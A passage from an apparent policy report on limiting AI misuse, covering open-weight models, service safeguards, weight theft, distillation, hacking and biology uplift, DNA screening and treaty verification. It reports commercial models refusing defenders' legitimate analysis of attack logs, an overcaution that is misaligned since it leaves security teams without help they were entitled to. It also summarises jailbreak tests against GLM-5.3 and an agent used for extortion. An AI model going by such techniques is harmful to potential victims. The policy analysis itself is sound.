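Chip tracking can find people who need thousands of chips. Criminals who only want to use a powerful model need far fewer, and because they never train one, they never apply for a licence or appear on a register of developers. They can get access in three ways:

| Route | What criminals need | Who can cut them off |
|---|---|---|
| A company's service | An account and a way around the safeguards | The company, at any time |
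| An open-weight model | A download, and anything from a few chips to a few dozen | Whoever rents them the chips, if they know what is going on |
| A stolen or distilled copy | A way into the developer's systems, or a very large number of the model's answers to train on | The company, until they have the weights or enough answers |

### Why nobody can recall a copy

The few chips that Barnett thinks a finished model needs are easy to rent. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, the parameters fill half the memory of a server with eight H100s. Renting that server costs about $16 an hour, at $2 per chip per hour.

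Larger models need more chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 for Kimi K3 (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). At the same price, that comes to about $3,100 a day, which would deter a teenager but not a gang funded by ransoms. A cluster of 64 chips is also far too small for any plausible registration rule to cover.

An office connection of one gigabit per second can send a copy of a top open model, about a terabyte, in a little over two hours, and the original stays in place. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop the spread while only a small group has a model, but verifying that nobody had made another copy would be extremely hard.

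Deletion is just as hard to prove, because an owner who shows inspectors an empty disk cannot prove that no copy exists elsewhere. Barnett adds that even tamper-proof records of a training run may not rule out a hidden copy, because someone could extract the weights through side channels, which are physical signals such as a chip's power use. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider.

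Authorities can still ask websites to make a released model harder to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove models, which significantly hinders many casual users. Existing copies remain after a model is removed, and the developer cannot make the people who have them install a safety fix.

### Controlling who uses a company's service

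A company that runs the model itself can read requests, refuse them and close accounts. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that it had banned a criminal who used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. By the time of the ban, he had already carried out the attacks.

Companies therefore check some customers in advance. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Since July 2026, the government has also had to approve the companies' lists of early partners, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

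Identity checks are harder to run on a model's users than on companies that rent thousands of chips. Ansari points out that a model service handles huge numbers of small requests, many from other programs. An attacker can spread a project over many false accounts so that none looks suspicious, and a company that inspects every request learns a great deal about its honest customers. Registration therefore works best for a few dangerous abilities that have few legitimate users.

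Safeguards raise the skill an attacker needs. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which profits if customers distrust open models. But CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found a similar difference with an earlier version. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model never refused any of ten tasks that involved building attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Experts can still get past Claude's safeguards, and AISI's specialists needed only a few hours to get malicious answers from Fable 5.

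Tight safeguards also obstruct defenders. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's security team wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. According to Commey, the commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Nobody knows how often this happens, but an AI company could prepare by giving vetted emergency responders a special mode.

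### Theft and distillation

The standard scale for protecting weights comes from the research organisation RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal them and defined five security levels by the attacker that each should stop:

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person for days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person for weeks, up to $10,000 |
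| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experts for months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading intelligence service, routine operation | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading intelligence service, top priority | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's security level 3 should be enough against most criminals. The EU's code of practice aims at roughly that level, since it asks developers to protect against insiders and against outside attackers who do not work for a state. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures did not cover the most sophisticated attackers. RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible and would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

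Criminals may also benefit when a state is the thief or the victim. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA. Within weeks, the WannaCry attackers used one of them to infect more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. A start-up with thousands of staff will find it difficult to keep its software secret if a leading spy agency cannot.

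The size of the weights gives defenders one advantage. If a company limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabit per second, a thief needs about three months to send out a terabyte. Compression can shorten that time, and the limit cannot be zero because the machines have to send out the model's answers. An insider can avoid the limit by copying the weights to a portable drive.

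Governments can make such measures a condition of a licence and prosecute thieves. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. He began copying files in 2022, but prosecutors did not charge him until March 2024. If he had taken model weights, he would have had almost two years to pass them on.

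Distillation is harder to prosecute because the copier only queries the model and keeps the answers. That usually breaks the company's terms of service, but it is unclear whether it breaks any criminal law. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks, so a simple per-account limit would not have stopped it.

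A distilled model is usually weaker than the original. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did much worse than American models at building attacks. But whoever distills a model also decides which safeguards to include, and if they publish the weights, criminals can use the copied capabilities without querying the original model.

### What a government can require before an open release

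A rule on open weights has to take effect before publication. One option is to require developers to modify the model as an attacker would and then test it. OpenAI did this voluntarily with gpt-oss, the open models it released in August 2025, by fine-tuning them for harmful use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger one scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory problems in biology. Other companies' open models scored about the same, which made it easier for OpenAI to argue that publication would add little.

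That argument is reasonable for a single release but weak for a series. Suppose ten companies in turn publish a model that is 2% more capable than the best one already available. Each company can truthfully say that it added little, yet the last model is about 22% more capable than the best one available before the series began. A regulator would have to judge releases against a fixed limit as well as against the models already available.

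Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training small models. Attempts to restore the missing knowledge with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning failed, whereas fine-tuning quickly removes ordinary refusals. But the models could still use such information if someone supplied it in a prompt. Filtering suits biology better than hacking, because a model that learns to write good software learns much of what it needs to attack software.

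Developers can also delay the release of a model's weights. In 2019, OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 to publish its full weights, as Commey recounts. Moonshot waited 11 days with Kimi K3, and Z.ai spent two weeks testing GLM-5.3 with security partners. Two weeks is enough to fix a few urgent flaws in widely used software, but too short for most organisations to install the fixes.

### How much models help hackers

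AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest range, which has stronger security controls than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The testers had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same help.

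Open models lag behind closed ones but are improving quickly. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's model, whose weights came out in November, matched Anthropic's June model on three new ranges. Neither model completed the hardest range.

The difference is larger for the difficult task of turning a known flaw into an attack. ExploitBench, a test built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, gives models 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser and measures how far they get. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 scored 32% in CAISI's testing, and GLM-5.2 had scored about 21%.

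Weaker models can still do damage if attacks are cheap and the target is slow to patch. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment that used fixes Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. AISI estimated that a long attempt on a cyber range cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which performed less well.

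These results show that models can now do much of a skilled attacker's technical work. They do not measure how much more harm criminals cause, since a real attacker also has to choose victims, avoid active defenders and collect money without getting caught. Anthropic's case with 17 victims suggests that one person can already do the work of a team, although one case is not enough to show how common this is.

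### How much models help with biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment so far, conducted in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus.

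| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the group with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

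This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. The models may still have made some difference, because only nine people completed the core tasks, and a trial of this size would probably not have detected even a doubling of the completion rate.

The results are different for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners had up to 13 hours for biology problems that need no laboratory. Those with AI did substantially better than those with only the internet and beat experts on several tests. The models often did even better on their own. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now also give better advice on laboratory problems than people with doctorates.

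The remaining obstacle is manual skill. It is weaker than the trial suggests for people with laboratory training, and models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. Nobody has published a comparable trial with the models of late 2026, or with trained people.

### What Aum Shinrikyo achieved and what the police missed

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows what a well-funded group could do without AI. It had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and its own laboratories. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

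The cult's biological programme failed. The cult worked on anthrax and botulinum toxin for years and tried to use both, but is not known to have killed anyone with either. The fullest account is CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study led by the former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, whose team interviewed cult members in prison. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's explanation that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, while growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". The cult's anthrax was also a harmless strain that vets use as a vaccine.

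Danzig's explanation fits the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which most people failed at the manual work. But Aum had years to practise, money to replace whatever it ruined, and staff who could carry out instructions. A group like that might gain much more than a beginner would from an expert adviser that could explain why an experiment had failed.

The police had many chances to stop the cult:

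| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | A lawyer opposing the cult vanishes with his wife and baby, and an Aum badge turns up in their home | Police do not solve the murders until 1995 |
| July 1993 | Tokyo residents complain of a foul smell from an Aum building | Officials keep a sample, but nobody finds anthrax in it until years later |
| June 1994 | A sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto kills eight people | Police suspect a local man whose own wife was among the poisoned |
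| November 1994 | Tests find traces of sarin production in soil near the cult's compound | Police plan a raid for 22 March 1995, and the cult attacks two days before it |

Japan had no law that specifically banned making sarin until April 1995, and police were wary of seeming to persecute a registered religion. More information would have helped them less than a willingness to act on what they already had. If a similar group used a company's AI service today, its requests might add one more warning, but a downloaded model would leave no record for anyone to check.

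### Criminal law and controls on physical steps

American law punishes the development of a biological weapon with up to life in prison, even if nobody uses it. Criminal penalties do little to deter people who expect to die or to end the world, and they rarely reach hackers whose governments will not extradite them. Owning a downloaded model is legal, so police usually need evidence of a plan or an attack before they can intervene.

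A biological attacker also has to obtain materials, which gives the state another chance to stop the attack. Many laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to specification. In DNA synthesis screening, the company compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. By their trade group's estimate, firms with about 80% of the market have promised to do this.

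The main federal rule in the United States has been a 2024 framework that required scientists with federal grants to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. It does not affect a criminal who pays for the DNA himself, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise it. Companies' promises to screen have not been reliable either. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, researchers at MIT ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 of them sent the material.

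AI can also help people get around screening. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that software could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening tools often failed to recognise them. The makers then improved the tools, which caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The remaining 3% is a reason to check customers as well as sequences. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA in-house, so a law would have to cover those too.

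Despite these gaps, compulsory screening is probably the cheapest useful measure against biological misuse. It works the same way whether the attacker used a company's service, a stolen model or no AI at all, and it inconveniences very few people. No similar measure exists against hackers, because they need no comparable physical material.

### The dispute over open weights

Opponents of open release argue that it defeats every other form of oversight. Once a dangerous model is public, identity checks, monitoring and stop orders apply only to people who choose to use a company's service. They say a single careless release would have this effect, and no later government could reverse it.

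Supporters reply that restriction delays the wrong people. Commey puts this in a simple model. Sophisticated attackers can steal a model, distil it or wait for a rival's, and they obtain a substitute at a constant rate *λ* per year. The chance that they still lack one after *t* years is then e^(−*λt*), which is also the share of the capability that an immediate open release would add for them. Commey uses 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, who have fewer ways to get one. Casual criminals have almost none, so their rate is close to zero:

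| Group | Chance of having a substitute after one year | What an open release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39% |
| Ordinary defenders | 50% | 50% |
| Casual criminals | About 0% | About 100% |

On these numbers, release helps defenders more than it helps the most dangerous attackers, as supporters claim, but it helps casual criminals most. Which effect matters more depends on how many casual criminals there are, how much harm each can do and whether defenders actually use the model. Commey's rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them, and each of the policies he compares is best under some assumptions.

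Supporters also point to benefits that have little to do with security. AISI notes that users can run an open model privately, adapt it and rely on it not to change, and that some safety research requires access to the weights. Open models also give customers an alternative to a few large companies. These benefits are plausible but poorly measured. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which is sympathetic to openness, acknowledges that studies of the economic effects of advanced open models are limited.

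The two sides disagree much less when they consider one capability at a time. For hacking, the case for openness is fairly strong, because defenders can use the same model to find and fix their own flaws, and a rival will probably publish something similar within months. The case is very weak for a model that could guide a small group through making a pandemic virus, because defenders cannot patch people's immune systems as they patch software, and a single use could do more harm than all the benefits of openness could offset. A sensible rule would leave most open models alone and forbid the release of any that passed a high threshold for biological capability, though it would bind only developers within reach of the government that made it.

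### How much time defenders have

If dangerous capabilities will spread anyway, governments can prepare for them. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues for making the most of "adaptation buffers", the periods between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread. She considers this more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread. As training becomes cheaper, a government would have to watch more and more people to stop them from building a given model.

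*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case and adds that controls on who may have a model also block its good uses. The Knight First Amendment Institute has published a related comparison with nuclear weapons. Governments could slow their spread, at enormous cost, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, but model weights have no such bottleneck.

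Open models trail closed ones by three to eight months, so the buffer lasts roughly that long. For hacking, The Decoder reports on a study that estimated the lag at 5.7 months and found that the length of tasks models can complete also doubles every 5.7 months. The best open model could therefore manage hacking tasks about half as long as the best closed one can.

A buffer helps only if defenders get the capability early and act on it. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected defenders in April 2026 through a programme called Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues say these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. By late September, Fasano and colleagues considered GLM-5.3 to have similar abilities. The defenders therefore had a lead of about five months, and a flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it.

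Commey gives a way to estimate whether that is enough. Suppose defenders put their protection in place at an average rate of *μ* per year, attackers find another route at rate *λ*, and the model becomes public after *τ* years. If waiting times are random and independent, the chance that a given defender is ready first is

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

With Commey's rate of 0.95 for attackers and a buffer of five months, the result depends heavily on the defender's speed:

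| Average time to put protection in place | Chance of being ready first |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% |
| 3 months | 71% |
| 6 months | 48% |
| 12 months | 29% |

A browser maker that automatically updates its users' software belongs near the top of this table, while a hospital with old equipment or a water company with one technician belongs near the bottom. Governments could therefore gain more by paying for repairs at organizations near the bottom than by adding a few weeks to the buffer. They could also require developers to warn them as soon as a dangerous ability appears inside the company, because outside defenders cannot start preparing for it until they know about it.

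Five months is far too short to prepare defenses against biological weapons. Vaccine developers had the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine almost 11 months later, which was a record. Better ventilation, stocks of masks and routine monitoring of sewage for new viruses would help against any pandemic, but they take years to put in place. Resilience can provide much of the protection against hackers, but governments will need to rely on prevention for longer against biological weapons, through DNA screening, restricted access and limits on what developers may publish.

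## Developers and governments in other countries

A ban on publishing dangerous models works only on developers against whom a government can enforce it. British police cannot search an office in Beijing, and an American judge cannot stop a training run in a country that ignores American courts. A government with strict rules therefore risks its own companies moving abroad and foreign ones continuing to publish such models.

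### Foreign companies with something to lose

A government has power over a foreign company that wants to sell to its citizens, because it can block those sales. The EU relies on this when it applies its AI Act to American developers. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned act, but he withdrew the threat within days. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance began in China in 2017, soon left, and for years claimed to have no headquarters. It still pleaded guilty in an American court in 2023 and agreed to pay more than $4 billion, because it had served American customers.

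Governments have much less power over a foreign company that gives its product away. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download its model weights.

A military laboratory may not want any foreign customers. Other governments can then influence it only through the chips, cloud services and banks it uses, or by pressuring the state that hosts it.

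### How easily a company could move

Changing a company's legal home is mostly paperwork, but an AI developer also needs staff, chips and electricity in the new country. The staff could move fastest. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They also cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant computing budget to build a frontier model.

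Chips and power are much harder to move. In a 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China had 15%. A company that left America could rent chips elsewhere, but most of the best ones are American designs that may need a US export licence. The November 2026 chip rule exempts companies with an American parent from the new licences for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, and a company that left could lose that exemption.

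Smaller firms do move abroad, though this may not end their home government's influence over them. Manus, a start-up that builds AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. After Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry began examining whether the deal complied with Chinese export controls.

For now, a company's threat to relocate is weak against the United States. It is stronger against a small country or a single American state, because the company can leave either without losing access to American chips. The threat will also become stronger if better training methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

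### The fear of falling behind

A foreign rival that continues development is a more immediate problem. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody else did, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. Baker, Kulp and colleagues observed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that American and Chinese lawmakers already seemed to be retreating from stricter rules for fear of losing ground to the other country.

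Game theory shows when an agreement could help. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 3, a race at 1, and holding back alone at 0. If racing alone is worth 2, the state does better by holding back whenever it is more than 50% sure its rival will too. Inspections could give it that confidence. If racing alone is worth 4, the state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so an agreement also needs a penalty for racing.

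People who think that a superintelligence (an AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task) would kill everyone, including its makers, see very little value in racing alone, while generals who expect to control it see a lot. Much of the disagreement about treaties comes from this difference.

### What inspectors would have to verify

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to check that:

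1. developers describe their declared computing accurately;
2. that computing obeys the rules;
3. declared data centres do no other large-scale work in secret;
4. no large undeclared data centres exist.

A state that wants to cheat will choose the kind of violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors catch 90% of violations of the first three kinds but only 20% of hidden data centres, a state can keep its risk of being caught to 20% by hiding a data centre.

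Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks:

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of what they compute | Basic versions exist, but secure ones may require new chips |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
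| Sensors | Meters track power use, and trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work | Needs research and new equipment |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Ready |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Already in use |

The three layers that are ready all depend on people. If each had an independent 30% chance of exposing a hidden data centre, at least one would succeed 66% of the time (1 − 0.7^3). But the chances aren't independent, because a state that vets and watches its staff carefully weakens all three layers. Automation weakens them too. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, any of whom might have talked, and a project that relied on AI systems to do the research would need far fewer people.

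The technical layers, by contrast, could show in detail what chips are doing, but they are not yet secure. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant security features. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million insecure chips, roughly what Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, could cost $120 billion. Ansari likewise rates the mechanisms a treaty most needs as the least mature. He would settle for hardware that shows evidence of tampering, as the seals on nuclear material do.

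In the meantime, as Barnett points out, states could use the crude method of switching off their AI chips and letting a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. This would be convincing for every chip the inspectors knew about, but the owners would lose all income from running existing models.

Even the full set of layers would leave much unchecked, because Baker and colleagues designed it for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Most of the layers would miss someone running a dangerous model on a few chips.

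### A limit of 16 chips

Scher and colleagues go much further and have drafted a full treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. The treaty would require states to put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored sites within 120 days. They estimate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the treaty's limit on training compute, so the owner of an exempt cluster could not easily exceed it.

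They are candid about how hard the limit would be to enforce:

| Size of site (H100s) | How easily others could find it |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy, from its buildings and power use |
| 10,000 | Probably still fairly easy for intelligence services |
| 1,000 | Unclear |
| Under 100 | Possibly quite difficult |

A site with 1,000 H100s could reach the training limit in about 12 to 23 days, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, and foreign agencies might never find it. The treaty relies on each state's own police to deal with sites that small, which a cheating government will not send.

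The draft also gives the United States and China a veto over challenge inspections, which are surprise visits to suspected sites, including sites on their own territory. Each inspection needs the consent of every member of an executive council, and those two countries are its first members. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues presumably chose the veto because neither power would sign without one. A refusal would at least look suspicious, and both countries would still have their own spies.

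Once the council approves an inspection, the host has 24 hours to admit the inspectors. During that time, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site, but someone could still send out a copy of the weights by cable. The inspectors would find the chips, which may be enough to prove that the site was illegal.

The limit does little to control the use of finished models. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the weights of a top downloadable model. Scher and colleagues accept this because they consider existing models tolerable. They warn that waiting until someone has trained a catastrophic model would mean monitoring far smaller machines.

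### Restrictions on research

Better training methods would weaken a chip limit just as they weaken a compute threshold. Even if efficiency only tripled each year, a limit equivalent to 16 chips today would have to fall below one chip within three years to give the same protection. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better general-purpose training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread training over many small sites. It does not restrict specific applications such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling. That boundary would cause constant disputes, because a better way to train a weather model may also work for a language model.

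*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance. Whistleblowing, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from staff could begin quickly. Automated review of a company's code is promising, but inspectors would need to know that the reviewing AI had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Methods for checking what monitored chips are doing need much more development.

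The most awkward evidence in the study is an analysis Scher cites of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft treaty would allow a cluster of that size to operate without monitoring. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would still need a big cluster to find out which of its ideas work at scale.

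Scher guesses that making such research a crime would reduce the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, gains that now take a year would take 10 to 100 years. He calls the estimate speculative, and it applies to people who fear prison or lose their funding. Those penalties would not deter AI systems that can do the research themselves, which need only unmonitored chips.

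States can secretly break bans on research. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The convention had no inspectors, so the case is weak evidence against a treaty that has them, but it shows that a determined state can keep a large workforce quiet for years.

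As Scher acknowledges, governments that interview scientists, read their code and monitor their jobs could also use these powers against dissidents. He considers whistleblower programmes among the least dangerous options, and suggests paying for information. An American programme for reporting financial fraud gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

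### When a state refuses

Scher and colleagues would start with diplomatic pressure, trade sanctions and visa bans. Sanctions helped bring Iran to a nuclear agreement in 2015, but North Korea has kept building nuclear weapons under UN sanctions since 2006. Denying countries AI chips might have more effect, because the chips typically stay useful for only a few years and most countries cannot make good ones. China can make some of its own, so denial would slow it more than stop it.

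If those measures failed, the draft treaty would allow "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A state taking such action would have to publish its reasons, name its targets and stop once the threat had ended. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

A state outside the treaty would not have made that promise. The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on self-defence under the UN Charter, but the Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not obviously an armed attack.

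Iran's experience suggests that force can delay a country's program but make it harder to monitor. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly created, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. After both countries bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer confirm the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. An AI model could also survive the bombing of a data centre if a copy of its weights exists elsewhere.

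Force is also implausible against the United States and China, the states that matter most, because both have nuclear weapons. An agreement between them would have to depend on each side's fear of what the other might do.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that such fear could restrain both sides without a long negotiation. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival close to dominance would sabotage the rival's AI project, because it would be in danger whether the rival controlled the new AI or lost control of it. Knowing this, neither side would try to gain dominance. The attacks could escalate from spying to hidden tampering with a training run, then to open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, and finally to missiles. Burying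 a data centre for protection would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one.

They reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the abilities it would ban, and because states would break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. They want inspections so that states can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. They also want governments to agree on what each step of escalation means and to build large data centres away from cities.

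Critics doubt that the balance would last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better security and surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible, and that relying only on the threat of missiles would be dangerously unstable. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that nobody knows where states' red lines on AI are, and that a lead of a few months could itself provoke strikes.

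The proposal's preference for covert sabotage also conflicts with its aim of deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert sabotage partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim may not notice an attack. But a state that blames a software bug learns nothing about its rival's resolve and will try again. A nuclear launch is also a single event that early-warning systems can detect, whereas an AI project becomes dangerous gradually and mostly out of outsiders' sight. MAIM may well describe what frightened governments would do, but it is a poor substitute for knowing what the other side is building.

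### What the nuclear record can and cannot teach

Supporters of an AI treaty can point to rivals who inspected each other's most sensitive weapons. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and Russia carried out hundreds of on-site inspections within a few years and shared almost all the flight data from their missile tests. They carried out another 328 under its successor, New START. These arrangements lasted only as long as both governments wanted them. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and New START expired in February 2026.

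The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with some 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. It has been weaker at finding undeclared facilities. Before the 1991 Gulf War, it regularly inspected Iraq's declared material while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme. The agency gained broader powers afterwards, but Baker and colleagues note that it has often learned of violations from national intelligence services.

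Private companies were central to the worst failure. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch engineering firm in the 1970s and took designs for uranium centrifuges back to Pakistan. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A factory in Malaysia made parts, a trader in Dubai handled orders, and engineers and workshops in Switzerland, Germany, Turkey and South Africa supplied the rest. The Malaysian firm said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003 Western agencies had a ship carrying the parts to Libya diverted and searched, and the network soon collapsed.

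The alleged smuggling through Megaspeed has the same pattern of middlemen and ordinary-looking orders. Still, Libya had spent years buying parts and never had a working enrichment plant, because centrifuges are hard to build and run. That delay gave the spies time to act. AI offers less of it:

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| What a cheat needs | Enriched uranium or plutonium, which nobody can copy | Chips, or a copy of weights that somebody else trained |
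| Amount needed | Fairly constant: the IAEA uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as its yardstick for one bomb | Falls severalfold each year |
| Evidence left behind | Particles that inspectors can find in dust | Mostly computer records, which the owner can delete |
| Effect of a small violation | A few hidden warheads change little between states with thousands | One hidden training run might defeat the whole agreement |

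The last row matters most to those who fear superintelligence. START could tolerate some cheating, but the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose has to stop every attempt to build superintelligence, anywhere. Occasional cheating would matter much less for a modest agreement, such as a shared duty to test models before release, and the nuclear precedents for that are more encouraging. In one respect, AI is also easier to control than uranium. Advanced chip production is highly concentrated, so a state that loses its supply will be left with ageing chips within a few years.

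### Where diplomacy stands

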